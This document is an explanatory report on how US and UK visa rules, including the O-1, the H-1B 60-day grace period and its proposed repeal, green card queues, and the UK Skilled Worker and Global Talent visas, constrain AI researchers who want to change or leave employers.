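An agent can file an O-1 petition for someone who is traditionally self-employed or who takes short jobs with many employers. If the agent represents several employers, the petition must include the contracts between the employers and the worker, and a full itinerary with the dates and places of work and each employer's name and address. These requirements suit a touring violinist better than a researcher who does not yet know which grants or consulting jobs she will get. Artists can add performances later without amending the petition, but the regulation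 does not give scientists the same option. An officer might also doubt that AI research is traditionally a self-employed occupation.

Sponsorship through her own company may suit a researcher better. She cannot file for herself, but under the January 2025 guidance a corporation or limited liability company that she owns can file for her, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA). The guidance stemmed from a Biden executive order that President Trump rescinded on January 20, 2025. Two weeks later, the association reported that the guidance was still in effect.

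She could prepare this while working at the lab. An O-1 worker can have more than one employer if each files its own petition before the work begins, according to Duke University's *Required Activities For Maintaining Status*. In principle, her company could get approval for a second, concurrent O-1, and she could then leave the lab with a sponsor already in place. But the company would need a real project and money to pay her, and her contract with the lab may forbid outside work.

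If the lab dismisses her before she has made other arrangements, it must pay for her journey back to the place where she last lived before entering the United States. An agent who filed the petition shares that liability. The rule does not entitle her to severance pay or a notice period. Her permission to work ends the day her job does, though the grace period may let her stay somewhat longer.

### The risk of traveling

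According to the University of Hawaii at Manoa's *Maintaining O-1 Compliance*, an O-1 researcher must be in the United States when a new employer files a petition for her, and she should avoid traveling abroad until USCIS decides. If she has to travel and still has her old job, she can re-enter on that employer's approval. If the old job has ended, she must wait abroad for the new employer's approval.

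Even a settled worker with an approved petition may need a new visa stamp to return to the US from a trip abroad. NDTV's *Unexpected And Crazy* reports on Zifan Wang, an AI research scientist at Meta with a PhD from Carnegie Mellon. Wang wrote that he had studied and worked in the US for about seven years when it denied him an O-1 stamp during a visit to China. He moved from San Francisco to London and said he looked forward to talking with people there who work on AI and AI safety.

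Gupta (2026), in *What is 'genius visa', held by Meta scientist denied US re-entry*, described the case on January 28 as a refusal of re-entry, but Wang's post describes a refused visa, which is normally a consulate's decision. His account is the only evidence, and it gives no official reason. He also wrote that he could not return "immediately" after the trip, so the refusal may not have been permanent. The case does show that qualifying for an O-1 does not guarantee return to the US. An H-1B researcher who needed a new visa stamp would face the same kind of risk, and a single case cannot establish which visa is safer.

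Consular appointments have also become harder to arrange. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore, applicants since September 2025 have had to seek an interview in their country of nationality or residence and should expect much longer waits. A researcher can avoid this by staying in the United States, where she can change employers without a new visa stamp, but for some people that means not seeing their parents for years.

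### Who gains from an O-1

University researchers with strong publication records gain the most from an O-1, because they can join a company without entering the H-1B lottery. So do graduates who have lost the lottery but have unusually good papers, and H-1B workers who are near the end of their six years without a green card application far enough along to extend them. An H-1B researcher who has already been counted against the cap and has several years left would gain much less. She would give up portability for extra time she may not need.

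New graduates with few papers will often fall short of the O-1 standard. The same may be true of research engineers whose names rarely appear on publications, and of safety staff who test unreleased models and cannot discuss the results. Some of them do excellent work, but an officer can only judge the evidence in the petition.

An O-1 can also make a household more dependent on one salary. The researcher's husband can live with her in O-3 status, the classification for O-1 workers' families, but he cannot work unless he gets authorization another way.

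## What happens to a researcher who leaves without a new sponsor?

A researcher on an H-1B or O-1 who leaves her job without a new sponsor can usually stay in the United States for up to 60 days, but she cannot work. Before then, a new employer has to file a petition for her, or she has to apply for another status or leave the country. In September 2026 the government proposed abolishing this grace period, so that her right to stay would normally end on the day her job ended.

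### The present rule

The grace period covers workers on H-1B, O-1, L-1, TN, H-1B1, E-1, E-2 and E-3 visas, and their dependents. According to the regulation in NAFSA's *8 CFR 214.1*, losing a job does not by itself put these workers out of status for up to 60 consecutive days or until their authorized validity period ends, whichever is shorter. A researcher whose approval expires three weeks after her last day therefore gets three weeks.

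A researcher can use the grace period once in each authorized validity period. A new approval starts a new validity period, which gives her another 60 days if she needs them later. But if she spends 50 days between jobs, starts the next one under H-1B portability, and USCIS then denies the new employer's petition, she has presumably used up her grace period, because the denied petition never gave her a new validity period.

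The Department of Homeland Security may shorten or eliminate the 60-day grace period at its discretion, and a researcher does not find out in advance whether it will. When USCIS reviews a later filing, it decides whether the grace period applied to her, according to EIG Law's *USCIS Updates Guidance for Nonimmigrant Workers Following an Employment Termination*. If it decides against her and refuses to extend her stay, she cannot appeal.

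Such refusals used to be rare but became more common in 2026, according to the law firm Fragomen's alert *United States* (2026). Another law firm, Fredrikson, describes people who received a Notice to Appear, the document that begins a deportation case, while still within their 60 days. Sometimes the old employer triggered the notice by withdrawing its petition, which an H-1B employer must do before it can stop owing the worker wages. Neither firm gives numbers, so the size of the risk is unclear.

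### Resignation, dismissal and notice

A researcher who quits over her lab's research agenda gets the same 60-day grace period as one whom the lab fires or lays off. But a researcher who resigns can start looking for a new job months before she leaves and propose her own last day, while a dismissed colleague may lose his job the day he hears the news.

The 60 days start the day after employment ends, and USCIS typically treats the last day for which the worker receives a salary or wage as the end of employment. According to *H-1B Chaos*, a collection of an immigration lawyer's answers to readers, these are calendar days, and the count depends on the period her pay covers, regardless of when the money arrives. A lump sum of severance paid in February is therefore unlikely to extend a job that ended in January.

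A researcher who works through a notice period on full pay is still employed, so her 60-day grace period has not started. Garden leave, when she stays on the payroll but does no work, is less clear. The usual test suggests that the 60 days begin only when her salary stops, but an officer might conclude that the job ended when she stopped working. The law firm Manifest Law (2026) notes that the proposal to abolish the grace period does not settle how severance or garden leave affects the end date either. A cautious researcher would count from the earlier date and keep her termination letter and final pay stubs.

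The end of the job starts the clock even if the employer has not yet withdrawn its petition.

### Sixty days, day by day

Suppose an H-1B researcher in San Francisco resigns on January 4, 2027. Her approval runs into 2028, she has already been counted against the cap, and the current rule still applies. On March 1 she accepts a job at a rival lab, which needs the same 11 days to file as in the earlier timetable.

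| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| | January 4 | She gives two weeks' notice |
| | January 15 | Her last day of work and pay |
| 1 | January 16 | The grace period begins |
| 45 | March 1 | She accepts the rival's offer |
| 56 | March 12 | The rival files its petition |
| 59 | March 15 | She starts work under portability |
| 60 | March 16 | Last day to file something or leave |

The researcher has gone eight weeks without pay, and the rival organization hiring her has met the filing deadline with four days to spare. If it had made the offer a week later, it would have missed the deadline unless it already had a certified labor condition application for the job. A researcher with 60 days to find a new sponsor therefore has about seven weeks to find a job, because the new employer needs the remaining time to prepare its filing.

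An O-1 researcher has even less time. If her new employer needs four weeks to gather evidence, she has to accept an offer by February 16, the 32nd day. She can stay while the petition is pending, but she cannot start work until USCIS approves it. If the employer files on March 16 and pays for premium processing, USCIS has until April 6 to act. By then she will have gone more than 11 weeks without pay. A request for more evidence would lengthen the wait.

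A researcher who is running out of time could take a job with whichever employer can file first and move to another later. This carries the usual risks of a bridge petition.

### If no employer has filed by day 60

The researcher can also stay by applying for a change of status, adjustment of status, or a special work permit for "compelling circumstances", according to USCIS's *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025). Only some people well into the green card process qualify for the last two. USCIS has since archived the page and labeled it out of date, but the regulation still lets workers in the grace period apply for an extension of stay or a change of status.

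An application that she files in time generally lets her remain while USCIS considers it, even after day 60. Whether she can work depends on the status she seeks. If her husband has a work visa, she may be able to become his dependent, and some dependents can work. She could enroll at a university, with limited rights to work as a student. Or she could apply to stay as a visitor, but the law bars visitors from skilled and unskilled labor, as The American Bazaar reports from USCIS guidance. A visitor can attend interviews but cannot use H-1B portability, so a lab that hires her has to get its petition approved before she starts.

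If she misses the deadline, USCIS normally cannot extend her stay. It may excuse a late filing if extraordinary circumstances beyond her control or the employer's caused the delay, she has not otherwise violated her status, and she is not in deportation proceedings. A hiring committee's slowness probably does not count as an extraordinary circumstance.

Otherwise she has to leave the country. A new employer can still petition for her while she is abroad, and she should not need to re-enter the lottery if she has H-1B time left. But she may need a new visa to return, and so face the consular delays described above.

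Her husband and children have the same 60 days. Her husband may be able to keep working then, even though she can't, if he has his own work permit, but the husband of an O-1 researcher usually doesn't have one. When the grace period ends, the whole family needs another basis to stay. They can generally apply for a change to visitor status on a single application. If she leaves the country to look for work from abroad, her husband and children normally have to leave too, even during a school term.

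### How quickly did laid-off workers find jobs?

The only figures on this come from the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023. In *90% of laid-off H-1B visa holders were able to find new work*, the economist Zweig (2023) reported that more than 90% of laid-off H-1B workers had found jobs that met the visa's requirements, and had done so 10 days faster than native workers. Zweig, who runs Revelio Labs, the company that produced the data, attributed the speed partly to visa holders' greater willingness to move to another state.

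These numbers are encouraging but have limits. Zweig's commentary does not give the sample size, explain how Revelio identified visa holders in publicly available workforce data, or state plainly that the 90% found work within 60 days. It also describes a different market, in which employers outside technology were hiring many of the people technology companies had let go. In 2026 some large employers are cutting back on sponsorship, and a specialist in AI safety has fewer possible employers than a typical software engineer. But the best-known labs compete hard for experienced researchers, so an individual may do much better than average.

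Zweig also found that only 49% of the visa holders changed roles after being laid off, compared with 67% of other workers, which may matter more to someone who left to do different work. Zweig attributes this to the requirement that an H-1B job relate to the worker's specialty. A tight deadline could have the same effect, since the quickest job to get is usually the one most like the previous job. A researcher who resigned to study how models work internally might accept another job training them because that offer arrived on day 40.

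### The proposal to abolish the grace period

The grace period took effect on January 17, 2017. Before then, workers whose jobs ended, by choice or not, were in violation of their status and had to leave the country immediately, according to the law firm Littler. DHS (2015) said it proposed the change to give employers and skilled workers more stability and flexibility.

DHS published a proposal to repeal the 60-day grace period on September 11, 2026. According to the official abstract in NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026), the repeal is meant to restore a "direct relationship" between a worker's status and the job that justified it, and to reduce administrative work. DHS argues that the worker was admitted to do a particular job, so her reason for staying ends when the job does. It also points out that no statute requires a grace period.

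The administrative argument is based on a count of petitions and applications in which officers may have had to consider whether the grace period applied. There were more than 1.9 million between October 2017 and May 2026, or roughly 220,000 a year. According to Manifest Law, an officer has to establish whether and when the job ended and decide whether to allow the grace period. Employers document departures in different ways, and sometimes payroll records are the only evidence.

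DHS used revoked petitions to estimate that an average of 65,752 foreign workers a year lost or changed jobs between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, according to IANS's *H-1B grace period plan draws 31,000 comments* (2026). A new employer filed for about 3,795 of them a year within the grace period.

The 3,795 are about 6% of the larger group, but this does not mean that only 6% of people who lose their jobs find another in time, because many of the others probably had a new petition in place before they left and never needed the grace period. The figure also leaves out people who used the grace period to change status, or to sell a house and pack.

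### Objections to the proposal

The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers, asked DHS on November 6 to withdraw the proposal. In its comment, Shen (2026) notes that DHS created the grace period under the same legal authority it now cites for abolishing it, a power to set the time and conditions of a foreigner's stay. This does not really contradict DHS's position, since the law does not require a grace period but does not seem to forbid one either. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether DHS has good enough reasons to change its policy.

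Shen calls the 1.9 million filings a "screening universe". DHS did not show how many of them needed more than a quick look, or how much time ending the checks would save. This is a strong objection, because officers would still need to know when a job ended. The regulation requires an employer seeking to extend a worker's stay to show that she kept her status until the employer filed the request, and without a grace period even a one-day gap would matter.

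Abolition could also create new work for USCIS. According to Shen, a worker who lost her job would have to apply immediately for visitor status to avoid staying unlawfully. When she found a new job, the employer would petition to restore her right to work, but under current policy USCIS could not decide that petition until it had approved the visitor application. Today a single petition is enough. The number of extra filings would depend on how workers responded. DHS expects workers who have no other right to stay to leave the country, and those who left would add to the workload of consulates instead of filing for visitor status.

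CCIA's *Ending H-1B Grace Period Fails Cost-Benefit Test* (2026), an analysis by a technology industry association, estimates the net cost of abolishing the grace period at $121 million to $762 million a year, with a central estimate of $263 million. Most of the cost is lost pay. For its lowest estimate, CCIA assumes that each of the 5,178 workers in DHS's count for fiscal year 2025 loses two months' pay at a median wage of $131,000 a year, for a total of $113 million. CCIA weighs the costs against about $3 million in savings for USCIS, an illustrative figure based on saving ten minutes on every relevant filing.

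The estimate may be too high. It assumes that everyone in DHS's count would have to leave the country and return, though some would get a new employer to file before their last day. DHS also expects some employers to give the jobs to US workers, according to Reuters' *Trump administration proposes ending H-1B grace period after job loss* (2026), and those workers would earn part of the pay that CCIA counts as lost. But CCIA's list of costs omits people who would stay in jobs they wanted to leave because it would be too risky to resign before finding a new sponsor. Among researchers who disagree with their lab's agenda, that might be the largest effect.

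The public had posted more than 31,000 comments by the time the comment period closed on November 10, but that total does not measure support for the proposal. DHS must review the comments before it can issue a final rule, and it had not issued one when IANS reported on November 11. Jeff Joseph, a lawyer at Manifest Law, expects the process to take at least a few months and notes that the 2016 rule took effect about 12 and a half months after it was proposed. At the same pace, abolition would take effect in late September 2027, unless a court delayed it.

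### The same resignation without a grace period

If the H-1B researcher in the example had no grace period after resigning on January 4 and working until January 15, she would be out of status on January 16. DHS would expect her, her husband and their children to leave at once. Her lab would still have to report her departure to the government, and Fragomen thinks this requirement could make deportation proceedings more likely for H-1B and O-1 workers than for some others.

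She could still accept the rival's offer on March 1, and the rival could still file on March 12. But she could not start on March 15, because portability requires her to be in H-1B status. With premium processing, USCIS would have to act by April 2. If it approved the petition and she had an unexpired visa, she might fly back and start a few days later, about three weeks behind the original schedule. If her visa had expired, she would first need a consular appointment, which could take months. If the courts revived the $100,000 fee on workers coming from abroad, the rival might also have to pay that.

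She could try to avoid the trip by applying for visitor status before January 15. She would then depend on the two successive filings that Shen describes, and she could not work until USCIS had approved both. USCIS could still excuse a late filing for reasons beyond her control. A worker whose lab closed without warning could make that argument, but a researcher who chose to resign would find it much harder. Resignation and dismissal could therefore have different consequences, although the present rule treats them alike.

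If the grace period were abolished, a researcher's safest course would be to keep her job until the new employer had filed to sponsor her. She could then move on the same terms as now, but she could no longer resign first and look for a job afterwards. A dismissed researcher would be worse off, because she might have no chance to arrange a new sponsor. If the lab told her on a Friday that it was her last day, she would be out of status on Saturday.

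The proposal does not specify what would happen to people already in the grace period when a final rule took effect. A researcher who plans to resign in 2027 without a new sponsor would need to find that out before giving notice.

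## How does waiting for a green card hold a researcher in place?

A researcher with a green card doesn't need a sponsor, but until she gets the card, her application can tie her to the employer that started it. She is most constrained before the government approves the employer's immigrant petition, because until then she has no place in the queue that she can take to another job. How long she waits after that depends largely on where she was born. At the current pace, a researcher born in Germany might finish two or three years after the first filing, while a colleague born in India with the same degree and job could need 13 years.

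### Before the queue

An employer usually begins with labor certification (PERM), the Labor Department's finding that no qualified US worker is available for the job. To get it, the employer asks the department for the prevailing wage, advertises the position and considers the applicants. The researcher can do little to speed this up.

According to Clark Hill's *Adjustment Portability*, an employment-based green card application is generally specific to the employer, the worker, the duties and the location. A material change in any of these can mean starting again, even if the researcher stays with the same employer. A researcher whose lab offers to make her a team leader therefore has reason to ask a lawyer whether the promotion would undo the application.

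Once the employer has the labor certification, it files an immigrant petition asking USCIS to approve her for a green card category. EB-1, for "priority workers," doesn't require labor certification. It includes outstanding professors and researchers, so a lab with a well-published employee may be able to skip that step. EB-2 is for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability, and EB-3 is for other professionals and skilled workers. Many AI researchers can use EB-2 because they have at least a master's degree.

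A researcher's priority date determines her place in the green card queue. It is normally the day the Labor Department received the certification application, or the day USCIS received the petition if her category needs no certification. Under the regulation in NAFSA's *8 CFR 204.5*, once USCIS approves the petition, she can generally keep that date for later petitions, even those filed by a different employer or in a different category. The main exceptions involve fraud or a serious error in the approval.

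Suppose the hypothetical safety researcher's lab applied for her labor certification on March 3, 2025, and USCIS approved the petition in October 2026. She could leave in November and keep her March 2025 priority date. If she had left in September, she would have lost 18 months of waiting, and her next employer would probably not have gotten her a new date before 2027. A researcher who decides in August that her lab's agenda is wrong therefore has a strong reason to stay until the petition is approved.

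An H-1B worker near her six-year limit may want to stay with her employer for another 180 days, because after that the employer can no longer cancel the petition her extensions depend on.

### Who waits, and for how long

The government could issue 186,317 employment-based green cards in fiscal year 2026, according to the US State Department's *Visa Bulletin* (2026). EB-1, EB-2 and EB-3 each get 28.6% of the total, about 53,000, plus some that other categories leave unused. Green cards for workers' spouses and children count toward these numbers too.

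No country can normally receive more than 7% of the year's family and employment green cards combined. When demand from one country exceeds that limit, the State Department divides the country's share among the categories. India's share of EB-2 comes to very roughly 3,700 people a year, including family members, unless applicants from other countries leave places unused. The limit is based on country of birth, so a Canadian citizen born in Delhi waits in the Indian queue. She can use her husband's country of birth instead if his queue is shorter.

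Each month the State Department publishes two sets of cutoff dates. People with a priority date before the approval cutoff can receive a green card. People with a date before the filing cutoff, which is usually later, can apply for adjustment of status in months when USCIS uses the filing cutoffs. USCIS used them for employment cases in October and November 2026 but not in August or September. The table shows the November cutoffs, from NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026).

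| Category | Born in India | Born in China | Born in most other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1, approval | February 1, 2023 | August 1, 2023 | No queue |
| EB-1, filing | July 1, 2024 | July 1, 2024 | No queue |
| EB-2, approval | November 1, 2013 | October 1, 2021 | April 1, 2025 |
| EB-2, filing | January 15, 2015 | January 1, 2023 | March 15, 2026 |
| EB-3, approval | January 22, 2014 | January 22, 2022 | June 15, 2024 |
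| EB-3, filing | January 15, 2015 | April 1, 2024 | August 1, 2024 |

India's approval cutoffs did not move in December, according to Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026). An Indian-born applicant who reaches the front of the EB-2 queue that month has waited just over 13 years. That wait is about five years for applicants born in China and 20 months for those born in most other countries. In EB-1, the wait is nearly four years for applicants born in India and a little over three for those born in China.

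These figures describe people who joined the queue long ago, and someone who joins today may wait longer. The cutoffs can also move backward. India's EB-2 approval cutoff went back ten months in June 2026, and in September the State Department issued no EB-2 green cards to Indian-born applicants. People born in most other countries had no EB-2 queue that September, but by November they had a cutoff 19 months in the past. This was partly because the State Department had moved many dates forward earlier in the year. It had done so because the administration's restrictions and limited operations at some consulates had reduced the number of immigrant visas it issued, leaving more places to fill.

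### Two researchers with the same priority date

Suppose the Indian-born researcher has a colleague born in Germany. The lab sponsors both in EB-2, both have a priority date of March 3, 2025, and both petitions are approved in October 2026. Nobody can forecast the Indian queue reliably, so the timetable below assumes that its cutoffs move forward one year every year. That may be optimistic, since the Indian EB-2 approval cutoff was further back in November 2026 than in May.

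| Step | Born in Germany | Born in India |
|---|---|---|
| Priority date | March 2025 | March 2025 |
| Petition approved | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Can apply for adjustment | November 2026 | January 2037 |
| Green-card portability begins | May 2027 | July 2037 |
| Green card possible | From November 2026, once USCIS decides | Spring 2038 |

If both were 30 when the lab began, he could be a permanent resident at 32 and she at 43. A Chinese-born colleague with the same priority date could apply for adjustment around January 2029, on the same assumption. If the lab had instead persuaded USCIS to approve the Indian-born researcher in EB-1 with that date, she might apply in summer 2027.

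Suppose a rival lab makes both of them an offer in June 2027. He may already have his green card, and if not, he can probably take his application with him. The rival would have to repeat the labor certification and the petition for her, but she would keep her March 2025 date. If the rival finishes the paperwork within the next nine years, she will lose no time in the queue.

The long queue limits a researcher's choice of employers for ten years or more, though leaving once may set her back very little. Every employer she works for in that time has to be willing to sponsor her temporary status, and at least one has to win a new labor certification or keep a job open for her until she gets her green card. She could spend two years at a small nonprofit that won't sponsor green cards and keep her place in the queue, but she could not easily build a career there. The new certification could also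 fail, for instance if the employer had recently laid off people who could do the job.

### Moving after the adjustment application

The researcher becomes less tied to her employer when she applies for adjustment of status. She and her husband can apply for work permits at the same time. If the cutoffs later move backward, USCIS generally keeps the application pending instead of rejecting it. Reaching the filing cutoff can therefore matter more to her freedom than getting the green card, which may be a year or more away.

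For the first 180 days after filing her adjustment application, a researcher still needs the original job offer. After that, green-card portability lets her move to another employer without a new labor certification or petition. Mintz's *USCIS Guidance on "Same or a Similar" Occupation for AC21 Welcomed* (2016) lists two other conditions: USCIS has approved the original petition, and the new job is in the "same or a similar occupational classification" as the one in that petition.

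Congress created this right in 2000 but didn't define "same or similar", and USCIS issued no guidance interpreting the phrase until March 2016, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. Before then, uncertainty seems to have stopped some people from moving. *Determining Whether a New Job is in "the Same or a Similar Occupational Classification"* (2015), USCIS's draft of that guidance, acknowledged concerns that workers were underusing portability because they could not predict the agency's decisions.

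The definition now appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). An occupation is the same if it resembles the old one "in every relevant respect", and similar if it "shares essential qualities or has a marked resemblance or likeness" with it. The researcher has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not. Under the draft, officers could look at duties, skills, education, pay and the Labor Department's six-digit occupation codes. Two jobs with the same code would generally count as the same occupation.

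This test does not depend on a researcher's agenda or her employer's opinions about AI. A researcher who moves from training models to behave well to studying how they work internally would usually remain a "computer and information research scientist", code 15-1221, and she would still design experiments, write code and report results. The same is true if she moves from a lab that builds frontier models to a nonprofit that criticizes them. However, the nonprofit may pay a third as much, and she should be ready to explain the gap because officers can compare wages.

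The occupational code on the original petition can complicate a move, though. Some lab staff do research under an engineering title, and the lab may have petitioned for them as software developers, code 15-1252. Research posts have a different code within the same large group of computer occupations. These staff could still move to a research post, but they would have to rely on the actual duties being similar.

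Moving into management is usually easier than the difference in codes implies. Managers have a separate major group, but the draft described promotion from an occupation to the related management job as normal career progression. A researcher who leaves to lead an interpretability team fits that description well. She would have a weaker case if she became head of operations for a whole company.

Moving from technical research to policy is the hardest of these changes. A policy analyst who writes briefings for legislators has different duties and probably needs different training, and the nearest occupational code is likely to be among the social sciences. A researcher might still succeed in making the move if the new job is mostly designing technical tests for regulators. Otherwise she would keep her priority date but need a new petition, or have to wait for the green card before changing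 fields. A safety researcher who decides that regulation matters more than experiments is therefore less free to act on that view than one who wants to run different experiments.

She may also be able to work for herself. BAL's *Final guidance released on job portability during green card wait* reports that the final 2016 guidance allows applicants who meet the other requirements to become self-employed. Her own research business would still have to offer work similar to the job in the petition.

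### Applying without an employer

A researcher can file two kinds of immigrant petition for herself: the EB-1A, for people of extraordinary ability, and the EB-2 national interest waiver, which exempts her from the usual job offer and labor certification requirements. She pays for the petition, her employer need not know about it, and no employer can withdraw it.

The EB-1A standard and evidence closely resemble those of the O-1A. For the national interest waiver, a researcher has to show that her proposed work has substantial merit and national importance, that she is well placed to advance it, and that the country would benefit from excusing her from the usual requirements. A safety researcher with a PhD and a clear plan may find this easier than proving that she is at the top of her field.

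The EB-1A's approval rate was 32% in mid-2026, far below the rate for O petitions, so a researcher with an O-1 can't count on getting an EB-1A. The 32% doesn't include the national interest waiver. Esterline (2026) points out in *Legal immigration in numbers* that recent decisions of every kind have been hard to follow because the government has been slow to release its data.

A researcher is still not free to leave once her green card petition is approved. The approval gives her a category and a priority date, but no immigration status or right to work. Until she can apply for adjustment of status and get a work permit, she still needs an employer to sponsor her H-1B or O-1.

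How soon a researcher can apply for adjustment of status again depends on her country of birth. A German-born researcher with a strong EB-1A case faces no EB-1 queue, so he can file the petition and the adjustment application together and could have a work permit within months. With a waiver, he would join the EB-2 queue, where the filing cutoff in November was about eight months in the past. An Indian-born researcher who files for a waiver today, with no earlier priority date, joins a queue whose filing cutoff is almost 12 years back. The EB-1A would help her far more, especially if she already has an older priority date from an employer's petition. With a date of March 2023, for example, she could have applied for adjustment as soon as USCIS approved the EB-1A.

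Even in the long queue, a waiver means she no longer needs each new employer to repeat the labor certification, so she could consider a nonprofit that would file an H-1B petition but not sponsor a green card. But the waiver also ties her case to the work she proposed. If she wrote the petition around interpretability and later moved into lobbying, an officer deciding her adjustment application could reasonably ask whether she still intended to do the work USCIS had approved.

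### The memorandum of May 21, 2026

Green-card portability depends on applying from inside the United States. Someone who applies through a consulate abroad has no pending adjustment application, so the 180-day rule can't protect her if she changes jobs. In 2026 USCIS made it less certain that researchers can apply from inside the country.

USCIS's policy memorandum *Adjustment of Status is a Matter of Discretion and Administrative Grace* (2026) describes adjustment as "extraordinary relief" that lets applicants avoid the ordinary process at a consulate. Before the memorandum, adjustment was already discretionary, but USCIS routinely granted it to people who qualified, according to Morgan Lewis' *USCIS Issues New Policy Memorandum on Adjustment of Status* (2026). Officers should now count applying from inside the country against an applicant, who needs "unusual or even outstanding" points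 in her favor to outweigh it, according to AILA's *New Lawsuit Challenges Administration Policies Threatening Green Card Applicants with Family Separation*.

USCIS spokesperson Zach Kahler went further, announcing that people in the country temporarily "must return to their home country to apply" except in extraordinary circumstances (quoted in Samson, 2026, *Trump admin walks back green card memo as Asian backlogs loom*). Taken literally, that would have sent almost every researcher on an H-1B or O-1 abroad for the last step of the green card process.

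The government soon retreated from that reading. *USCIS Gaslights Public with New Policy* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Law and Border, says the press reported on May 29 that a USCIS spokesperson had said the policy was not a "blanket change" and would not stop anyone who properly qualified. The commentary adds that USCIS had issued no official guidance saying so. DHS then described the memo as a restatement of existing law. Meanwhile, business groups had been privately lobbying against the memo. The US Chamber of Commerce warned officials about its effect on employers' workforces, and the technology industry complained to the White House, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Samson (2026), *Business lobbying, court ruling rattle Trump's green card crackdown*. USCIS later issued a clarification, but Mintz's *USCIS Issues Clarification of Policy Memo* (2026) still found the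 memo's scope and practical effect unclear.

In June a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that USCIS's indefinite hold on applications from nationals of the 39 countries on the president's travel ban list was unlawful, according to Law360's *Judge Slams Gov't For 'Pretextual' Immigration Filing Pause*. The ruling matters a great deal to a researcher from Iran, for example, but it left the May memo in place.

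AILA and its partners filed a lawsuit challenging the memo in Boston on October 5. The plaintiffs include university professors and academic unions, according to *Lawsuit Challenges USCIS Over New Green Card Restrictions* (Rojas, 2026). They have asked the judge to block both the memo and the August policy on thinly documented applications, which USCIS applies even to people who filed before the policy existed.

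The memo makes portability riskier for a researcher considering a move, even if officers rarely refuse anyone because of it. If she relies only on the work permit that comes with a pending application, a denial ends her right to work and probably her right to stay. She can protect herself by also keeping H-1B or O-1 status, but then she again needs a sponsor, because her new employer has to file a petition for her. She would normally keep her priority date after a denial, so she could still apply through a consulate.

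### The refusal of Kai Chen

Being denied a green card can force a researcher to leave the country even when her employer wants to keep her. In April 2025, more than a year before the memo, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote on X that the government had denied a green card to his colleague Kai Chen. Chen, a Canadian who had lived in the United States for 12 years, had to leave. Brown said Chen planned to keep working for OpenAI remotely from Vancouver.

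Brown first presented the refusal as a threat to American leadership in AI. He later posted that there might have been a paperwork problem with the original filing about two years earlier. This is a colleague's tentative explanation, not an official reason, but it is the only cause Brown reported. He did not link the refusal to a change of job or a dispute about research. A filing error can surface years later, when the researcher may have little chance to correct it without leaving.

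## Are researchers in the UK freer to move?

A researcher in the UK on a Global Talent visa can leave an employer almost as freely as a British citizen can. A researcher on a Skilled Worker visa depends on a sponsor much as an H-1B holder does, and cannot start a new job until the Home Office approves it. Contracts may restrict both more than they would in California, because UK courts enforce non-compete clauses they consider reasonable.

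### The Skilled Worker visa

Suppose two Indian citizens work on the same safety team at a London lab. She has a Skilled Worker visa and he has a Global Talent visa.

A sponsored researcher's permission covers one role with one sponsor, under a particular occupation code and salary, according to *Skilled Worker Change of Employment Rules 2026*, a guide by the law firm DavidsonMorris. If she joins another company, even one in the same corporate group, she needs a new certificate of sponsorship and must apply for a new visa. She has no equivalent of H-1B portability, so she can't start the new job while she waits.

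Side work may be easier in the UK than on an H-1B. According to *Update your visa if you change job or employer*, a sponsored researcher must update her visa if she takes a second job of more than 20 paid hours a week. She might be able to take a job with fewer hours without a new application, if it meets the visa's other conditions and her contract with the lab allows it.

When her job ends, the Home Office usually cuts her remaining permission to 60 days, the same length as the current US grace period. The government may lengthen this. In the Budget of October 28, 2026, it promised to "work towards" up to six months for the highest-skilled sponsored workers, according to the text reproduced in Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’*. The text gives no start date or definition of "highest skilled," so a researcher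 who resigns this winter can't rely on it.

An employer may also be able to recover some of its costs from a researcher who leaves. Mid Cheshire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Changing employers* warns sponsored staff that they may owe fees when they leave if their contract has a repayment clause. An AI lab could presumably use such a clause too, though the sum would matter less to someone on an AI lab's salary.

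### The Global Talent visa

According to *Apply for the Global Talent visa*, her colleague could have applied for his visa directly if he had won one of the listed prizes. Otherwise, an organization authorized by the Home Office first had to endorse him as a leader or potential leader.

An AI researcher can seek endorsement in digital technology or in research. Tech Nation, which supports technology companies, reviews digital technology applications, usually in five to eight weeks. Research applications go to bodies such as the Royal Society and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. An applicant with an eligible research job, an individual fellowship or a UKRI-approved grant usually gets a decision within two weeks, according to *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader*. Others can have their application peer reviewed, which takes about five weeks.

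An employer can therefore help someone get the visa. According to the Budget text, more than 100 research-intensive businesses can now support applicants through one of the research routes, an increase from 2025. But such a company has much less power over the researcher afterwards than a sponsor would, because the researcher is free to leave.

The visa lasts up to five years, and he can renew it as often as he likes if he still meets the criteria. Five years cost him £5,941 in fees and healthcare surcharges. His wife would pay the same and, the Royal Society notes, could also work. The Royal Society put the standard fee for a five-year Skilled Worker visa at £1,751 in 2025, before the surcharge.

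The Global Talent visa sets no minimum salary, but holders cannot claim most state benefits, so they need savings if they resign without another job. Unlike researchers on the O-1, the nearest US equivalent, they do not have to prove their standing again for each new employer.

### Who falls short

The share of applicants who win an endorsement is hard to establish. The Home Office commissioned the research company Ipsos to evaluate the route, but both rounds of the evaluation studied people who had already obtained the visa (Worsley, Matthews and colleagues, 2022, *Global Talent visa evaluation*; Ames, Jensen and colleagues, 2024, *Global Talent visa evaluation*), so they cannot show how many others failed or why.

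The people most likely to miss out on an endorsement are probably those who also struggle to get an O-1, such as staff whose best work is confidential. New graduates may do better than under the O-1, because the UK also accepts "potential" leaders. Some Skilled Workers could probably get an endorsement but have never applied, since their employer offered to sponsor them and handle the paperwork.

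People who finished a degree at a listed leading foreign university within the past five years can also apply for a High Potential Individual visa, according to the Home Office's *High Potential Individual (HPI) route evaluation*. Holders need no sponsor, but they can generally stay only two years, or three with a doctorate, and cannot extend the visa. The government plans to widen the list to the world's top 150 institutions and raise the yearly cap in proportion. A new PhD graduate could use the time to try working at a small nonprofit and publish enough to apply for a Global Talent visa.

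### The same resignation under each visa

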